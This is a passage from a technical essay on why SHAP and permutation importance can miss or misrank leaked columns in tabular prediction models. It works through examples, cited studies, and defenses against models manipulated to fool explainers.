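The models differ only on the two impossible rows. Let $a$ be the output when $L$ is "yes" and $P$ is "no", and $b$ the output when they are the other way round. The interventional values are

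$$\phi_L=\frac{1+a-b}{4},\qquad \phi_P=\frac{1-a+b}{4}$$

No real prediction depends on $a$ or $b$. If the model returns a probability, both lie between 0 and 1, and the share that goes to $L$ can be anything from nothing to everything. If the score has no limits, the attributions have none either. With $a-b=3$, for example, $L$ gets 1.0 and $P$ gets −0.5. (Someone who wanted a clean chart could choose these outputs deliberately.)

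Frye and colleagues generalize the point to data in which a few hidden factors generate many columns. The columns then obey constraints, such as $L-P=0$ here. Adding any multiple of a constraint to the model changes no prediction on real rows, because the added term is zero there, but it does change the interventional explanation.

### How a leak can end up third

Adding zero in this way can bury a leak by accident. Suppose the lender's table records income twice, as an annual figure $X_1$ and a monthly figure $X_2$, which differ only by rounding. Both are legitimate, and their correlation is 0.9999. The leak $Z$ is independent of them and has a weight of 2, and all three columns are standardized. Income should have a weight of 1, but the model learns

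$$f=X_1+9\,(X_1-X_2)+2Z=10X_1-9X_2+2Z$$

The difference between the two incomes is close to zero for every real borrower, so the predictions are almost the same as with $X_1+2Z$. The importance scores are not:

| Column | Mean absolute interventional SHAP | Mean absolute observational SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income, weight 10 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 200 |
| Monthly income, weight −9 | 7.2 | 0.4 | 162 |
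| Leak, weight 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Both incomes together | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 |

The leak contributes twice as much as income, but it ranks third in the interventional chart, with about a tenth of the total bar length. The two income features have long bars because the explainer scores impossible rows. For a borrower whose income is two standard deviations above average, it combines $X_1=2$ with other borrowers' monthly incomes, which average 0. The expected score rises to 20, although real scores have a standard deviation of only about 2.2. Adding the signed SHAP values of the two incomes in each row would rank the leak first, but the auditor would have to think to group them.

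Ridge regression would avoid such large weights, but an unpenalized regression can produce them, and something similar has happened on real data. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with interaction terms (products of pairs of columns) to the Boston Housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 columns. The model was accurate, explaining about 92% of the variance in the test prices. It predicted a price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars) for one house, but the SHAP value of the property-tax rate was 448. For one of the artificial rows used to compute that value, the model predicted a price of −1,000. The SHAP values for highway access, which is strongly correlated with the tax rate in these data, were as low as about −400.

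Permutation importance was affected just as badly. Shuffling the top column, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised the mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so the model then did far worse than guessing the average price for every house. When Borgonovo and colleagues allowed only replacement values that fit the rest of the row, the column's importance fell to 0.72.

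A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected. Its predictions are averages of training outcomes, so it can't return a price outside the range it was trained on. That probably protects many audits of tree ensembles from absurd numbers like these, but a prediction within that range can still be wrong.

### Experiments with known answers

Hooker and Mentch wanted to explain why permutation importance tends to exaggerate the importance of correlated columns. They simulated ten columns and an outcome equal to their weighted sum plus a little noise. Columns 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, and the rest had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Columns 1 and 2 were either independent or had a correlation of 0.9. In each of 50 simulations, they trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 rows.

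When the columns were independent, every model ranked the columns correctly. When columns 1 and 2 were correlated, the forests and neural networks ranked them above columns 3 to 5, which had the same weight, and often above the column with a weight of 1.2. The linear regressions still ranked the columns correctly because they had recovered the true weights. A linear model with weights of 10 and −9 on columns 1 and 2 would have ranked them incorrectly.

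A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a random forest. The outcome depended only on column 1, but column 2 had a correlation of 0.9 with column 1. Shuffling column 2 can give a row with two low values a high value in column 2, a combination that almost never occurs in the training data. Each tree then predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same final branch as the shuffled row. Depending on where the tree split, these may be rows in which both columns are low or rows in which both are high. Some trees therefore make a high prediction, and the irrelevant column seems to matter. With neural networks, predictions varied much more from one trained network to another in these sparse regions than elsewhere.

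This bias could help or hurt a leak audit. If several correlated columns share a leak, the exaggeration offsets some of the dilution. If the leak is in one independent column, correlated legitimate columns can rank above it. Hooker and Mentch also found large differences between importance with and without retraining on real data, in a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 columns. Temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when they shuffled that column and retrained the forest.

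Aas and colleagues simulated data for which they could calculate the observational SHAP values, then measured how far each method's estimates were from those values. With three normally distributed columns and a linear model, Kernel SHAP did well when the columns were independent, but it was worse than every alternative they tried once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed columns and an XGBoost model, the mean absolute error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP, 1.181 for the path-dependent tree method, and 0.199 for their best method.

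In the linear tests, the whole gap comes from the choice of value function, because a linear model behaves predictably even on impossible rows. With XGBoost, the gap could also come from bad predictions on those rows, and the two causes are hard to separate.

The choice of method can even reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to predict mortgage default from 28 columns of bank-account data, sorted into twelve groups. In their method's explanation for one customer, one group raised the predicted risk most. In Kernel SHAP's, the same group lowered it most. An auditor would get opposite impressions of the same columns from the two methods, and the true values are unknown here.

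Frye and colleagues compared explanations with a known answer that did not depend on either value function. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 columns. In 99% of the rows, every column was a noisy reading of the same hidden yes/no state. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five columns showed the opposite state. An isolation forest, a tree ensemble that detects unusual rows, identified every outlier. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest values to the first five columns. A quarter of the interventional SHAP explanations failed this test even with very little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Observational SHAP made far fewer errors.

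The errors came from the artificial rows. When the explainer is given only some of the ordinary columns, all of which show "yes", it fills in the rest from random rows, half of which have the opposite state. The resulting mixture of "yes" and "no" looks like an outlier before the explainer has included any of the odd columns. This is good evidence that impossible rows can cause wrong explanations, though outlier detection is close to a worst case because the model is designed to react to unusual combinations. A default model that has learned to detect contradictions between columns might be similarly vulnerable.

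### Making the artificial rows realistic

The obvious remedy is to fill in the unknown columns with values that suit the known ones, but this requires an estimate of how the columns depend on one another. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) state this requirement in the subtitle of *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, the published version of the earlier paper: "variable importance requires at least one more model".

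The simplest such model assumes that the columns follow a multivariate normal distribution, so it needs only their means, variances and correlations. A Gaussian copula relaxes this by converting each column to a normal shape, drawing values there and converting them back, which keeps every value within the column's real range. Aas and colleagues also tried weighting the training rows by their similarity to the row being explained:

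$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the two rows, measured only on the known columns, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A small $\sigma$ makes the estimates noisy because they depend on a few close matches, while a very large one weights all rows equally, as ordinary Kernel SHAP does. When many columns are known, almost no training rows are close. The method with an error of 0.199 therefore used similarity weights for up to three known columns and the normal distribution for four or more. Categorical columns, such as occupation, are hard for all of these methods to handle.

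Frye and colleagues used neural networks instead. One approach trains a generative model, which learns to produce realistic values for the hidden columns. The other trains a surrogate model to predict the original model's output directly from an incomplete row. The researchers compared both with ordinary splicing by the mean squared difference between the estimated output and the model's output on the complete row:

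| Dataset | Ordinary splicing | Generative model | Surrogate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Abalone (shellfish) age | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Census income | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.025 |

The error can't reach zero because an incomplete row doesn't fully determine the output. For drug use, the lowest achievable error was 0.0436, and the surrogate almost reached it. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative approach for the same precision. But each model needs its own surrogate, whereas one generative model can serve all models trained on the same data.

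Errors in any of these estimates cause errors in the attribution. In the earlier example of a model that used calls but not late fees, the correct observational values were 1.1 for calls and 0.9 for late fees. If the explainer estimates the correlation at 0.6 instead of 0.9, the values become 1.4 and 0.6, and the mistake is not visible in the chart.

*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that assumes a multivariate normal distribution and estimates the correlations in a way that remains stable in small samples. To save computing time, the method samples fewer sets of highly correlated columns, then reweights the results to correct for this. By default, it fills each hidden column with its expected value given the known ones.

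That default can also create impossible rows. For example, the earlier tree returns 100 if both flags are "yes". If the flags match for 90% of borrowers and one is known to be "yes", Corr-SHAP fills the other with 0.9, a value no borrower has. If the tree splits at 0.5, it treats 0.9 as "yes" and returns 100, although the correct expected score is 90.

There is also little evidence for using Corr-SHAP in leak audits. In one of its tests, four columns had correlations of about 0.99 with one another, but the outcome depended only on the first. Corr-SHAP spread the credit evenly over all four, while the path-dependent tree method and permutation importance concentrated it on one or two. El Hamdi and colleagues count the even spread as a success because the columns carry the same information. But if the first column were a leak and the others were legitimate proxies, an auditor would prefer a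 method that concentrated the credit on the first. The typical size of Corr-SHAP's values matched Kernel SHAP's on all four test datasets, but this doesn't show that either method was accurate.

Permutation importance can also be calculated with more realistic rows. Borgonovo and colleagues transform the columns to normal distributions, predict one column from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors and convert the result back. They proved that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the data. On the Boston data, this method cut the importance of large-lot zoning from 220 to 0.72. Another method in the same paper has the same theoretical guarantee but cut it only to 54. Evidently the Gaussian copula assumption did not hold well enough for the two methods to agree.

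A team can also avoid artificial rows by retraining the model without the column, or with the column shuffled, and testing it on real rows. This requires training a new model for each column, and it measures how useful the column is to the training procedure rather than its effect on the original model.

Both realistic shuffling and retraining have a more serious drawback for leak audits, which is that they measure only what a column adds to the others. According to Hooker and Mentch, for a linear model the realistic permutation importance of a column with weight $\beta_j$ is

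$$2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j\mid X_{-j})$$

where the variance is what remains of column $j$ once all the other columns are known. Dropping the column and retraining gives half as much. For the two incomes, almost no variance remains, so their scores fall from 200 and 162 to about 0.04 and 0.03. The leak keeps its 8 and ranks first. But if the leak has an exact copy, both columns score zero, as they do under leave-one-column-out. So the remedy that exposes a leak hidden by impossible rows can hide one that has copies. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing correlated columns jointly and retraining, though the group has to be complete.

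An easier precaution is to compare the model's outputs on the artificial rows with its outputs on real ones, as Borgonovo and colleagues did for the Boston houses. If the artificial rows produce scores of 20 when real scores rarely exceed 5, the auditor should not trust the chart. The comparison is less useful for a random forest, whose outputs stay in the normal range even when they are wrong.

### Does it matter what the model does on such rows?

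Defenders of interventional SHAP can reply that a model's output on an impossible row is still a fact about the model. Rozenfeld argues that the method is sound and that the trouble comes from sparse data and models that extrapolate badly, practical problems that people can often at least partly fix. Frye and colleagues object that splicing rows together is not a controlled test of how the model uses a column, because the spliced rows can fall in regions where the model's behavior is arbitrary.

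The defense has some merit for leaks, because a column that is empty at prediction time can make an impossible row routine. If the lender's software stores the empty call flag as "no" while another system still records late fees, $f=L$ and $f=P$ give different predictions, and only their interventional explanations give any warning of the difference.

The same argument doesn't justify the chart with the two incomes. Barring a data-entry error, no future applicant will have a high annual income and an average monthly one, so the bars of 8.0 and 7.2 describe behavior that will never affect a prediction. Interventional SHAP averages over both kinds of artificial row without distinguishing them. An auditor who already suspects certain columns can avoid mixing the two by setting only those columns to the values they will have at prediction time, then checking how much the predictions change.

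## Can a leaked column matter while its SHAP value is near zero?

A leaked column can have a short bar in a SHAP bar chart even when it has no proxies and all the explainer's artificial rows are realistic. The chart averages over every row, so a column that decides a few predictions and barely affects the rest looks unimportant. A column can also have a SHAP value of zero on a row where changing it would greatly change the prediction.

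### A leak in one row out of a hundred

Suppose a hospital uses logistic regression to predict death. One input is a yes/no code that staff enter only for patients who are already dying. It appears in 1% of rows, as many diagnosis codes do, and has a weight of 3 on the log-odds scale. Another input is a legitimate blood test with a weight of 0.2. Its values follow a standard normal distribution and are independent of the code.

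The code's mean is 0.01, so its attribution (weight times distance from the mean) is 3 × 0.99 = 2.97 for patients who have it and −0.03 for everyone else. Its mean absolute SHAP value is

$$0.01\times2.97+0.99\times0.03\approx0.06$$

The blood test's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16, so its bar is more than twice as long as the code's. Yet the code multiplies a patient's predicted odds of death by $e^3$, or about 20, which would raise a predicted risk of 10% to 69%.

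A yes/no column with weight $w$ that is "yes" in a share $p$ of rows has a mean absolute SHAP value of $2wp(1-p)$. To match the blood test, the code would need a weight of about 8, which would multiply the odds of death by roughly 3,000. A rare leak can therefore be an almost perfect predictor and still rank below a weak legitimate one.

A beeswarm plot, which draws each row as a separate dot, helps only if it includes the leaked column. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* documentation, it shows ten columns by default, ranked by mean absolute SHAP value. Any standard normal column with a weight above 0.075 outranks the code, so ten such columns would keep it off the plot. The documentation says this ranking gives less emphasis to "rare but high magnitude impacts" and suggests sorting by the largest absolute value instead.

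Squaring the values before averaging, then taking the square root, also gives large effects more weight. Both methods put the leak first here:

| Summary of each column's SHAP values | Leaked code | Blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Root mean square | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Largest absolute value in 10,000 rows | 2.97 | about 0.8 |

The maximum depends on a single row, so one data-entry error can send a harmless column to the top of the ranking. The maximum can also miss the leak if the auditor explains only a sample of the rows. With 100 random rows, there is a 37% chance that none has the code.

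Another option is to chart SHAP values for only the patients who died. If the model is accurate and patients without the code have a risk of about 10%, around 6.5% of the patients who died have the code. The code's mean absolute SHAP value across all the patients who died is then about 0.22, which ranks it above the blood test.

Overall accuracy also averages over rows, so it can hide the damage when a rare column goes wrong after deployment. *Explainable AI for Trees* tested this on a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. The researchers swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The change wasn't visible in the model's overall error, but it was obvious when they used SHAP to divide the error, rather than the prediction, among the columns. The same method exposed a previously unnoticed, temporary fault in the general anesthesia records. It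 could probably also expose a rare leak that stops working in deployment, but only once the true outcomes are known.

### A zero on one row

Rarity is not the only cause of a low SHAP value. Take a model with one column, $f(x)=x^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. The average output is 1, so at $x=1$ the SHAP value is

$$\phi(1)=f(1)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]=1-1=0$$

But moving $x$ from 1 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 4. The SHAP value of zero means only that the prediction equals the average prediction. A model that ignored $x$ and always returned 1 would have the same prediction and SHAP value on this row.

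This column would still show up in the global chart, because its SHAP values range from −1 at $x=0$ to 3 at $x=2$, with a mean absolute value of about 0.97. But an auditor who examines only one prediction, perhaps after a customer complaint, could miss it. Even in the lender's linear model, collection calls have an attribution of zero for a borrower who received an average number of them.

### A zero on every row

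*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a column's interventional SHAP value can be zero on every real row even though the model depends on that column. In the paper's example, the values of two columns lie on a ring. The explainer also runs the model on points off the ring, and the researchers chose the model's outputs there so that one column's SHAP value is zero on the ring.

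A smaller example shows how the cancellation works. A lender has two equally large branches. Branch A records collections reviews as $L=1$ (bad) or $L=-1$ (good), each for half its borrowers. Branch B never does reviews, so $L$ is always 0 there. The review happens after the loan is made, so $L$ is a leak. The model returns $L$ for branch A and $-3L$ for branch B. The branch B rule doesn't affect predictions for real borrowers, because $L$ is 0 for all of them there.

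Take a branch A borrower with $L=1$ and a score of 1. The average score is 0. If the explainer reveals $L$ first, it combines $L=1$ with both branches, which gives scores of 1 and −3 and an average of −1. Revealing the branch then raises the score to 1. In the other order, revealing branch A leaves the expected score at 0, and revealing $L$ raises it to 1. The attributions are

$$\phi_L=\tfrac12[-1-0]+\tfrac12[1-0]=0$$

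$$\phi_{\text{branch}}=\tfrac12[1-(-1)]+\tfrac12[0-0]=1$$

The same cancellation occurs for $L=-1$, and the SHAP value of $L$ is also zero throughout branch B. Within branch A, the leak alone determines whether the score is 1 or −1, but SHAP gives all the credit to the branch column.

A model is unlikely to learn a multiplier of exactly −3 by accident. With a multiplier of −2, the leak would get 0.25, and with a multiplier of 1 it would get the full 1.0. So this example shows that a zero doesn't prove a leaked column is unimportant, but it is weak evidence that such zeros are common.

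Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose fixing this by shuffling every column independently before calculating SHAP values. The calculation then produces SHAP values for the impossible rows as well as using them. In the lender's example, a shuffled row can have $L=1$ in branch B, where the leak's SHAP value is −2. Over all the shuffled rows, the leak and the branch column each have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5.

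They proved that if a column's SHAP value is zero on every combination of values that shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on that column on any of them. They also proved a result for small values. If the model has $d$ columns and outputs between 0 and 1, and a column's mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data is at most $\epsilon$, then some function that ignores the column approximates the model on those data with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$.

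This bound is too loose to be much use in a typical audit. With 20 columns and $\epsilon=0.001$, it allows a mean squared error of 0.4, but always predicting 0.5 would give at most 0.25. The bound is also on an average, so it doesn't rule out a rare leak. The hospital code changes the predicted risk from 10% to 69%, but ignoring it would add only about 0.003 to the mean squared difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aim to make the already common practice of discarding columns based on SHAP sounder, but they don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for this.

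### Can attributions do worse than an auditor hopes?

The example of $x^2$ is a special case of a theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem covers attribution methods that meet two conditions:

- The method is *complete* if its attributions obey the sum rule.
- The method is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each column, a column's attribution depends only on its own function.

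Interventional SHAP meets both, as does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for observational SHAP but did not prove one.

The theorem also assumes that the column can take a continuous range of values around the row, and that some of the background data lies outside the small neighborhood the auditor cares about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior near the row with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

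Now suppose an auditor uses one row's attributions to decide whether small changes in a column would affect the prediction. Specificity is the probability of clearing the column when they would not, and sensitivity is the probability of flagging it when they would. Both refer to the least favorable model in the class. The theorem states that for any decision rule based on the attributions,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le1$$

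Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so no such rule is guaranteed to beat it.

The proof constructs two models, one that responds to the column near the row and one that does not. It then adjusts their outputs farther from the row, which changes the average prediction, until both models have the same attribution, so the auditor cannot use it to tell them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this result to the search for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

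This is a worst case, and most trained models are not built to be adversarial. To see what happens in practice, the researchers trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and larger ones on three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They then varied one numerical column or pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range and measured how much the output changed. Finally, they tested whether the size of the attributions could identify the features with unusually large effects.

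SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, including those on a second task, predicting whether raising a value would raise the output. Simpler methods that examine the model near the row, such as LIME or the model's gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

These are poor results for SHAP, but the task is harder than most leak audits. An auditor usually wants to know whether the model uses a column at all, or what the model does when the column is empty, rather than whether a small change affects one prediction. A column can have a large effect across the dataset but almost none when its value in a particular row changes by up to 10% of the column's range.

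The theorem does not apply to linear models. On any row where a column's value differs from its mean, the auditor can recover the column's weight by dividing its attribution by that difference. Tree ensembles also fall outside the theorem's exact assumptions, because their outputs change in steps rather than along slopes. The theorem does not cover yes/no columns either, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves a related result for models whose inputs and output are all yes/no. The paper calls a column relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of columns whose values guarantee the prediction, and shows that an irrelevant column can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

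### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a direct alternative. An auditor who wants to know whether changing a column changes the prediction can change the column and run the model again. For $x^2$, one extra run at $x=2$ shows that the zero SHAP value was misleading.

They calculate how many runs this takes when there is a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. Suppose the column can move by up to $\delta$, and the auditor wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$. With $n$ randomly chosen values, the test never flags a column that has no effect, and it detects a real one with probability

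$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The fraction is the smallest share of the range in which the effect can be visible, because $L$ limits how fast the output can rise or fall. With $L=1$, a 5% change in the column and a 1% effect on the output, the fraction is 0.4, so five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of columns that have to change together. For a group of ten, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

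The formula doesn't apply to trees, whose output can jump at a split. But for a given row, a tree ensemble's output is constant between one column's neighboring split points, so testing one value in each interval finds every output that changing the column can produce. A yes/no code needs only one extra prediction per row. In the hospital example, removing the code from the patients who have it would lower their log odds by 3, however rare those patients are.

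### When does an explanation rule anything out?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more broadly when an explanation of a prediction is informative to an auditor who knows what class of model produced it. They call the explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other rows that the auditor would otherwise have considered possible.

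By this definition, interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A row's SHAP values depend only on the average output and the outputs at points that share at least one column value with the row. A very deep tree can produce any predictions on a finite set of other rows by giving each its own tiny branch that contains none of those points. It can then adjust its remaining outputs to keep the original row's SHAP values unchanged. The theorem assumes continuous data, so two random rows almost never share a value.

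SHAP becomes informative if the auditor knows that the tree's depth is limited, since a tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ different outputs and can't fit every function. This may not help much with a large ensemble, because adding up 100 trees of depth 6 can produce a function that would need a single tree hundreds of levels deep.

Günther and colleagues proved that any finite number of SHAP explanations, including the thousands behind a global chart, is still uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. But they count an explanation as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some models much less likely than others, which is the kind of evidence an audit usually relies on.

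They also say that explanations can still be a useful heuristic for debugging, which seems right for leaks. A data team doesn't need a guarantee to investigate a suspicious column at the top of the chart, since it can settle the question by checking the history of the data. The theorem is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to use a chart that shows no leak to certify that none exists.

### How data preparation changes the ranking

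A column's SHAP ranking also depends on how the data team represents it. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used SHAP to explain an XGBoost model that predicted from census data whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000. For one person, age ranked first, with a SHAP value of 0.99. The researchers then grouped ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median age in its range. With the same model, the SHAP value fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth.

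They also retrained the model with age grouped into different ranges. Age's rank moved by up to 20 places for some people, and it often fell three to five places where it had originally been first. Its average importance rose as the number of ranges increased. Some of this reflects a real change in the model, because broad ranges contain less information than exact ages. An auditor comparing two charts can't tell from the ranks alone how much of the difference comes from that change.

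Merging categories can cause a similar problem. When Hwang and colleagues reduced race to "White" and "everyone else", the average SHAP value of race fell only slightly, but the share of people for whom it ranked first fell drastically.

One-hot encoding, which replaces a category column with a separate yes/no column for each category, may be the step that hides leaks most. Suppose a leaked status column has 20 equally common codes, and half of them raise a linear score by 1 while the other half lower it by 1. As a single column, it has a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.0. After one-hot encoding, each code's column has a mean absolute SHAP value of only $2\times1\times0.05\times0.95\approx0.095$. The model's predictions haven't changed, but the importance chart now has 20 short bars instead of one long one, all below the blood test's 0.16. Adding the 20 columns' signed SHAP values within each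 row, then averaging the absolute totals across rows, gives the original 1.0.

The choice of background data matters too, because it sets the average against which SHAP compares each row. Suppose the auditor of the hospital model uses 100 random patients as the background. If none of them has the rare code, the code's mean absolute SHAP value over the whole dataset is 0.03. With one such patient it is 0.06, and with two it is 0.09. Choosing the background deliberately can have a larger effect. Suppose a borrower's number of collection calls is $Z=2$ in standardized units. If the lender uses only borrowers who defaulted as the background, and their average is 1.5, the calls get an attribution of 0.5 instead of 2.0.

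Bilodeau and colleagues found that the baseline also affected how well Integrated Gradients worked. A baseline of zero, which was each feature's average after rescaling, generally worked less well than a baseline of each feature's minimum. They saw no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

### Meaningless columns that crowd out a leak

A leak can also rank too low because other columns rank too high. In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, Loecher (2020) trained a random forest to predict survival on the *Titanic* from age, sex, passenger class and passenger ID, which is an arbitrary number. SHAP gave the ID a substantial share of the importance. In the SHAP explanation for passenger 42 in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023), the ID had the second-largest effect and passenger class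 was a distant fourth.

The cause is overfitting. A column with many distinct values gives a tree many places to split, and the tree can easily find one that separates the survivors in the training data by chance. SHAP then credits the column for those splits. Loecher describes this as violating the rule that a missing column should get no credit, but the ID is not missing and the forest does use it. The attribution can therefore be correct for the model even if it is no help in understanding survival.

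The result is a milder form of the bias that impurity-based scores have against yes/no flags. In one of Loecher's simulations, only a two-valued column affected the outcome, but SHAP still inflated the importance of a continuous column and of those with more categories. A larger test had 50 columns with between 2 and 51 values each. Five of the first ten, which had the fewest values, affected the outcome. The table gives each method's AUC for ranking relevant columns above meaningless ones:

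| Importance score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Gini importance | 0.10 |
| SHAP, using only rows that each tree trained on | 0.56 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| SHAP, using all rows | 0.66 |
| SHAP, using only rows that each tree did not train on | 0.73 |
| Best corrected version of Gini importance | 0.92 |

SHAP did far better than ordinary Gini importance, but it still ranked a meaningless column above a relevant one about a third of the time. Permutation importance was no better here, although it assigned almost no importance to the *Titanic* ID. These forests had very deep trees and the simulated effects were weak, so a strong leak should stand out more. Boosted models with shallow trees are probably less prone to this misranking.

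Loecher proposes a correction that compares two sets of SHAP values for each column, one from trees trained on the row being explained and one from trees that weren't. The two sets should agree for a useful column and be almost unrelated for a meaningless one. The method fits a line between the two sets and multiplies the column's SHAP values by the line's slope, which shrinks the values for meaningless columns towards zero. For passenger 42, the ID's contribution became tiny. The correction should leave a strong leak's SHAP values largely intact, because a leak also predicts the outcome in held-out rows.

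An ID near the top of the chart could still be a leak, as in Kaufman and colleagues' example of patient IDs that correlated with disease. Loecher's check for the *Titanic* can help distinguish a leak from noise. Scrambling the passenger IDs barely changed their SHAP values, so the forest had been fitting noise. If the IDs had contained a strong leak, their SHAP values would have been much smaller after scrambling them and retraining the model.

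## What does a clean chart show when the model's owner wants it clean?

The failures described so far can happen without anyone intending them, but a model's owner may also want a clean chart. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, report that researchers have built classifiers that decide on a sensitive feature such as race but look innocuous in LIME and SHAP explanations. This is possible because explainers also test a model on impossible rows, where its answers don't affect any real prediction.

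When the audited party controls the model, a clean chart alone can't rule out that the model relies on a column. Popoola and Sheppard argue more generally that an explainer with access only to a model's inputs and outputs can't certify that the model's reasoning is fair, although such audits can still be useful in practice.

The researchers built these models on purpose, so their work doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. A hospital that buys a model from a supplier has reason to worry about deception, but a data team looking for leaks in its own model has little.

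### Who would hide a leak?

The demonstrations involve sensitive features, but they also apply to leaked ones because an explainer works only with numbers. Every step of the calculation would be the same if the feature were the number of collection calls instead of race.

A lender that discriminates may profit from it for years, whereas a lender that relies on a leak loses money once the model goes into use and the column is empty. Hiding a leak therefore benefits only someone who is rewarded before then, such as a seller. Suppose a company offers a hospital a model that predicts death with an AUROC of 0.97 because it uses diagnosis codes finalized after discharge. The hospital asks for a SHAP chart as reassurance, and the company could lose the sale if the chart showed the model's reliance on those codes. Contestants and researchers whose success depends on a test score could have the same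 motive. The seller would have much less to gain from hiding the leak if the hospital paid according to the model's accuracy on new patients.

### What have defenses caught?

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) presents a test for an auditor who can only send rows to a model and read its decisions. The auditor first records the model's decisions on a set of real rows. For each artificial row that LIME or SHAP generates, the test finds the most similar real rows and checks whether the model made the same decision on them as on the artificial row. Unusually frequent disagreement suggests that the model treats the explainer's rows differently from real ones, and the test summarizes the disagreement in one score for the whole model.

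Carmichael and Scheirer used three datasets: COMPAS (risk scores for criminal defendants in Florida), German Credit (loan applicants) and Communities and Crime (US communities). With each explainer, they tested three honest models and five manipulated ones. For SHAP, the honest models scored 0.00 or less and the manipulated ones 0.12 or more, so any cutoff between those values separated them. For LIME, only a cutoff between 0.11 and 0.12 did. They worked out these ranges after seeing the scores, but a real auditor would have to set a cutoff in advance, and a margin of 0.01 is too narrow to rely on.

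A second procedure discards artificial rows with suspicious answers, generates new ones and recalculates the explanation. On German Credit, the researchers scored how highly SHAP ranked the columns that the model really used. The score was 0.24 for the honest model, 0.12 for the manipulated one, and 0.27 for the manipulated one after this procedure.

Another defense is to generate more realistic artificial rows. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, did this with generators that learn from the training data how columns vary together. On the same three datasets, they counted how often each explainer ranked the sensitive column first. Their test was fairly demanding because they gave the manipulated models the improved generators too.

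The best generator, which uses a set of random trees, made LIME considerably harder to deceive on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. That dataset has 100 columns, many of them population shares that must add up to 1, and the researchers think the generators failed to capture these strict rules. Their modified SHAP was easier to deceive than their modified LIME. IME, an older method that also estimates Shapley values, was quite robust without any changes. The failure on Communities and Crime is discouraging for leak audits because business tables contain many strict rules, such as a debt-to-income ratio that must match the debt and income columns.

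*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) limits the calculation to realistic regions of the data. In the paper, altering a function only where real data are scarce changed the interventional SHAP values but left the restricted method's values stable. However, the restricted method gave a less accurate account of how each input affects the output. An auditor could face a similar problem with any method that makes the rows more realistic, because it moves SHAP towards the observational version, which can spread a leaked feature's credit over its proxies.

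*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) tests a combination of two explainers that fail in different ways, multiplying each column's LIME value by its SHAP value. The tests used COMPAS and manipulated models of varying quality, measured by F1 score, where 1 is perfect. SHAP began to give misleading explanations at an F1 of about 0.5 and got gradually worse as the score rose. LIME failed abruptly at about 0.75. The combined method kept its explanation accuracy above 0.8 until an F1 of about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME.

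These manipulated models targeted LIME or SHAP, and none targeted SHLIME. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison. Multiplying the LIME and SHAP values is also questionable for an audit. If either value for the leak is near zero, the product is near zero too, however large the other value is. Two negative values give a positive product, so the result no longer shows whether a column raised or lowered the prediction.

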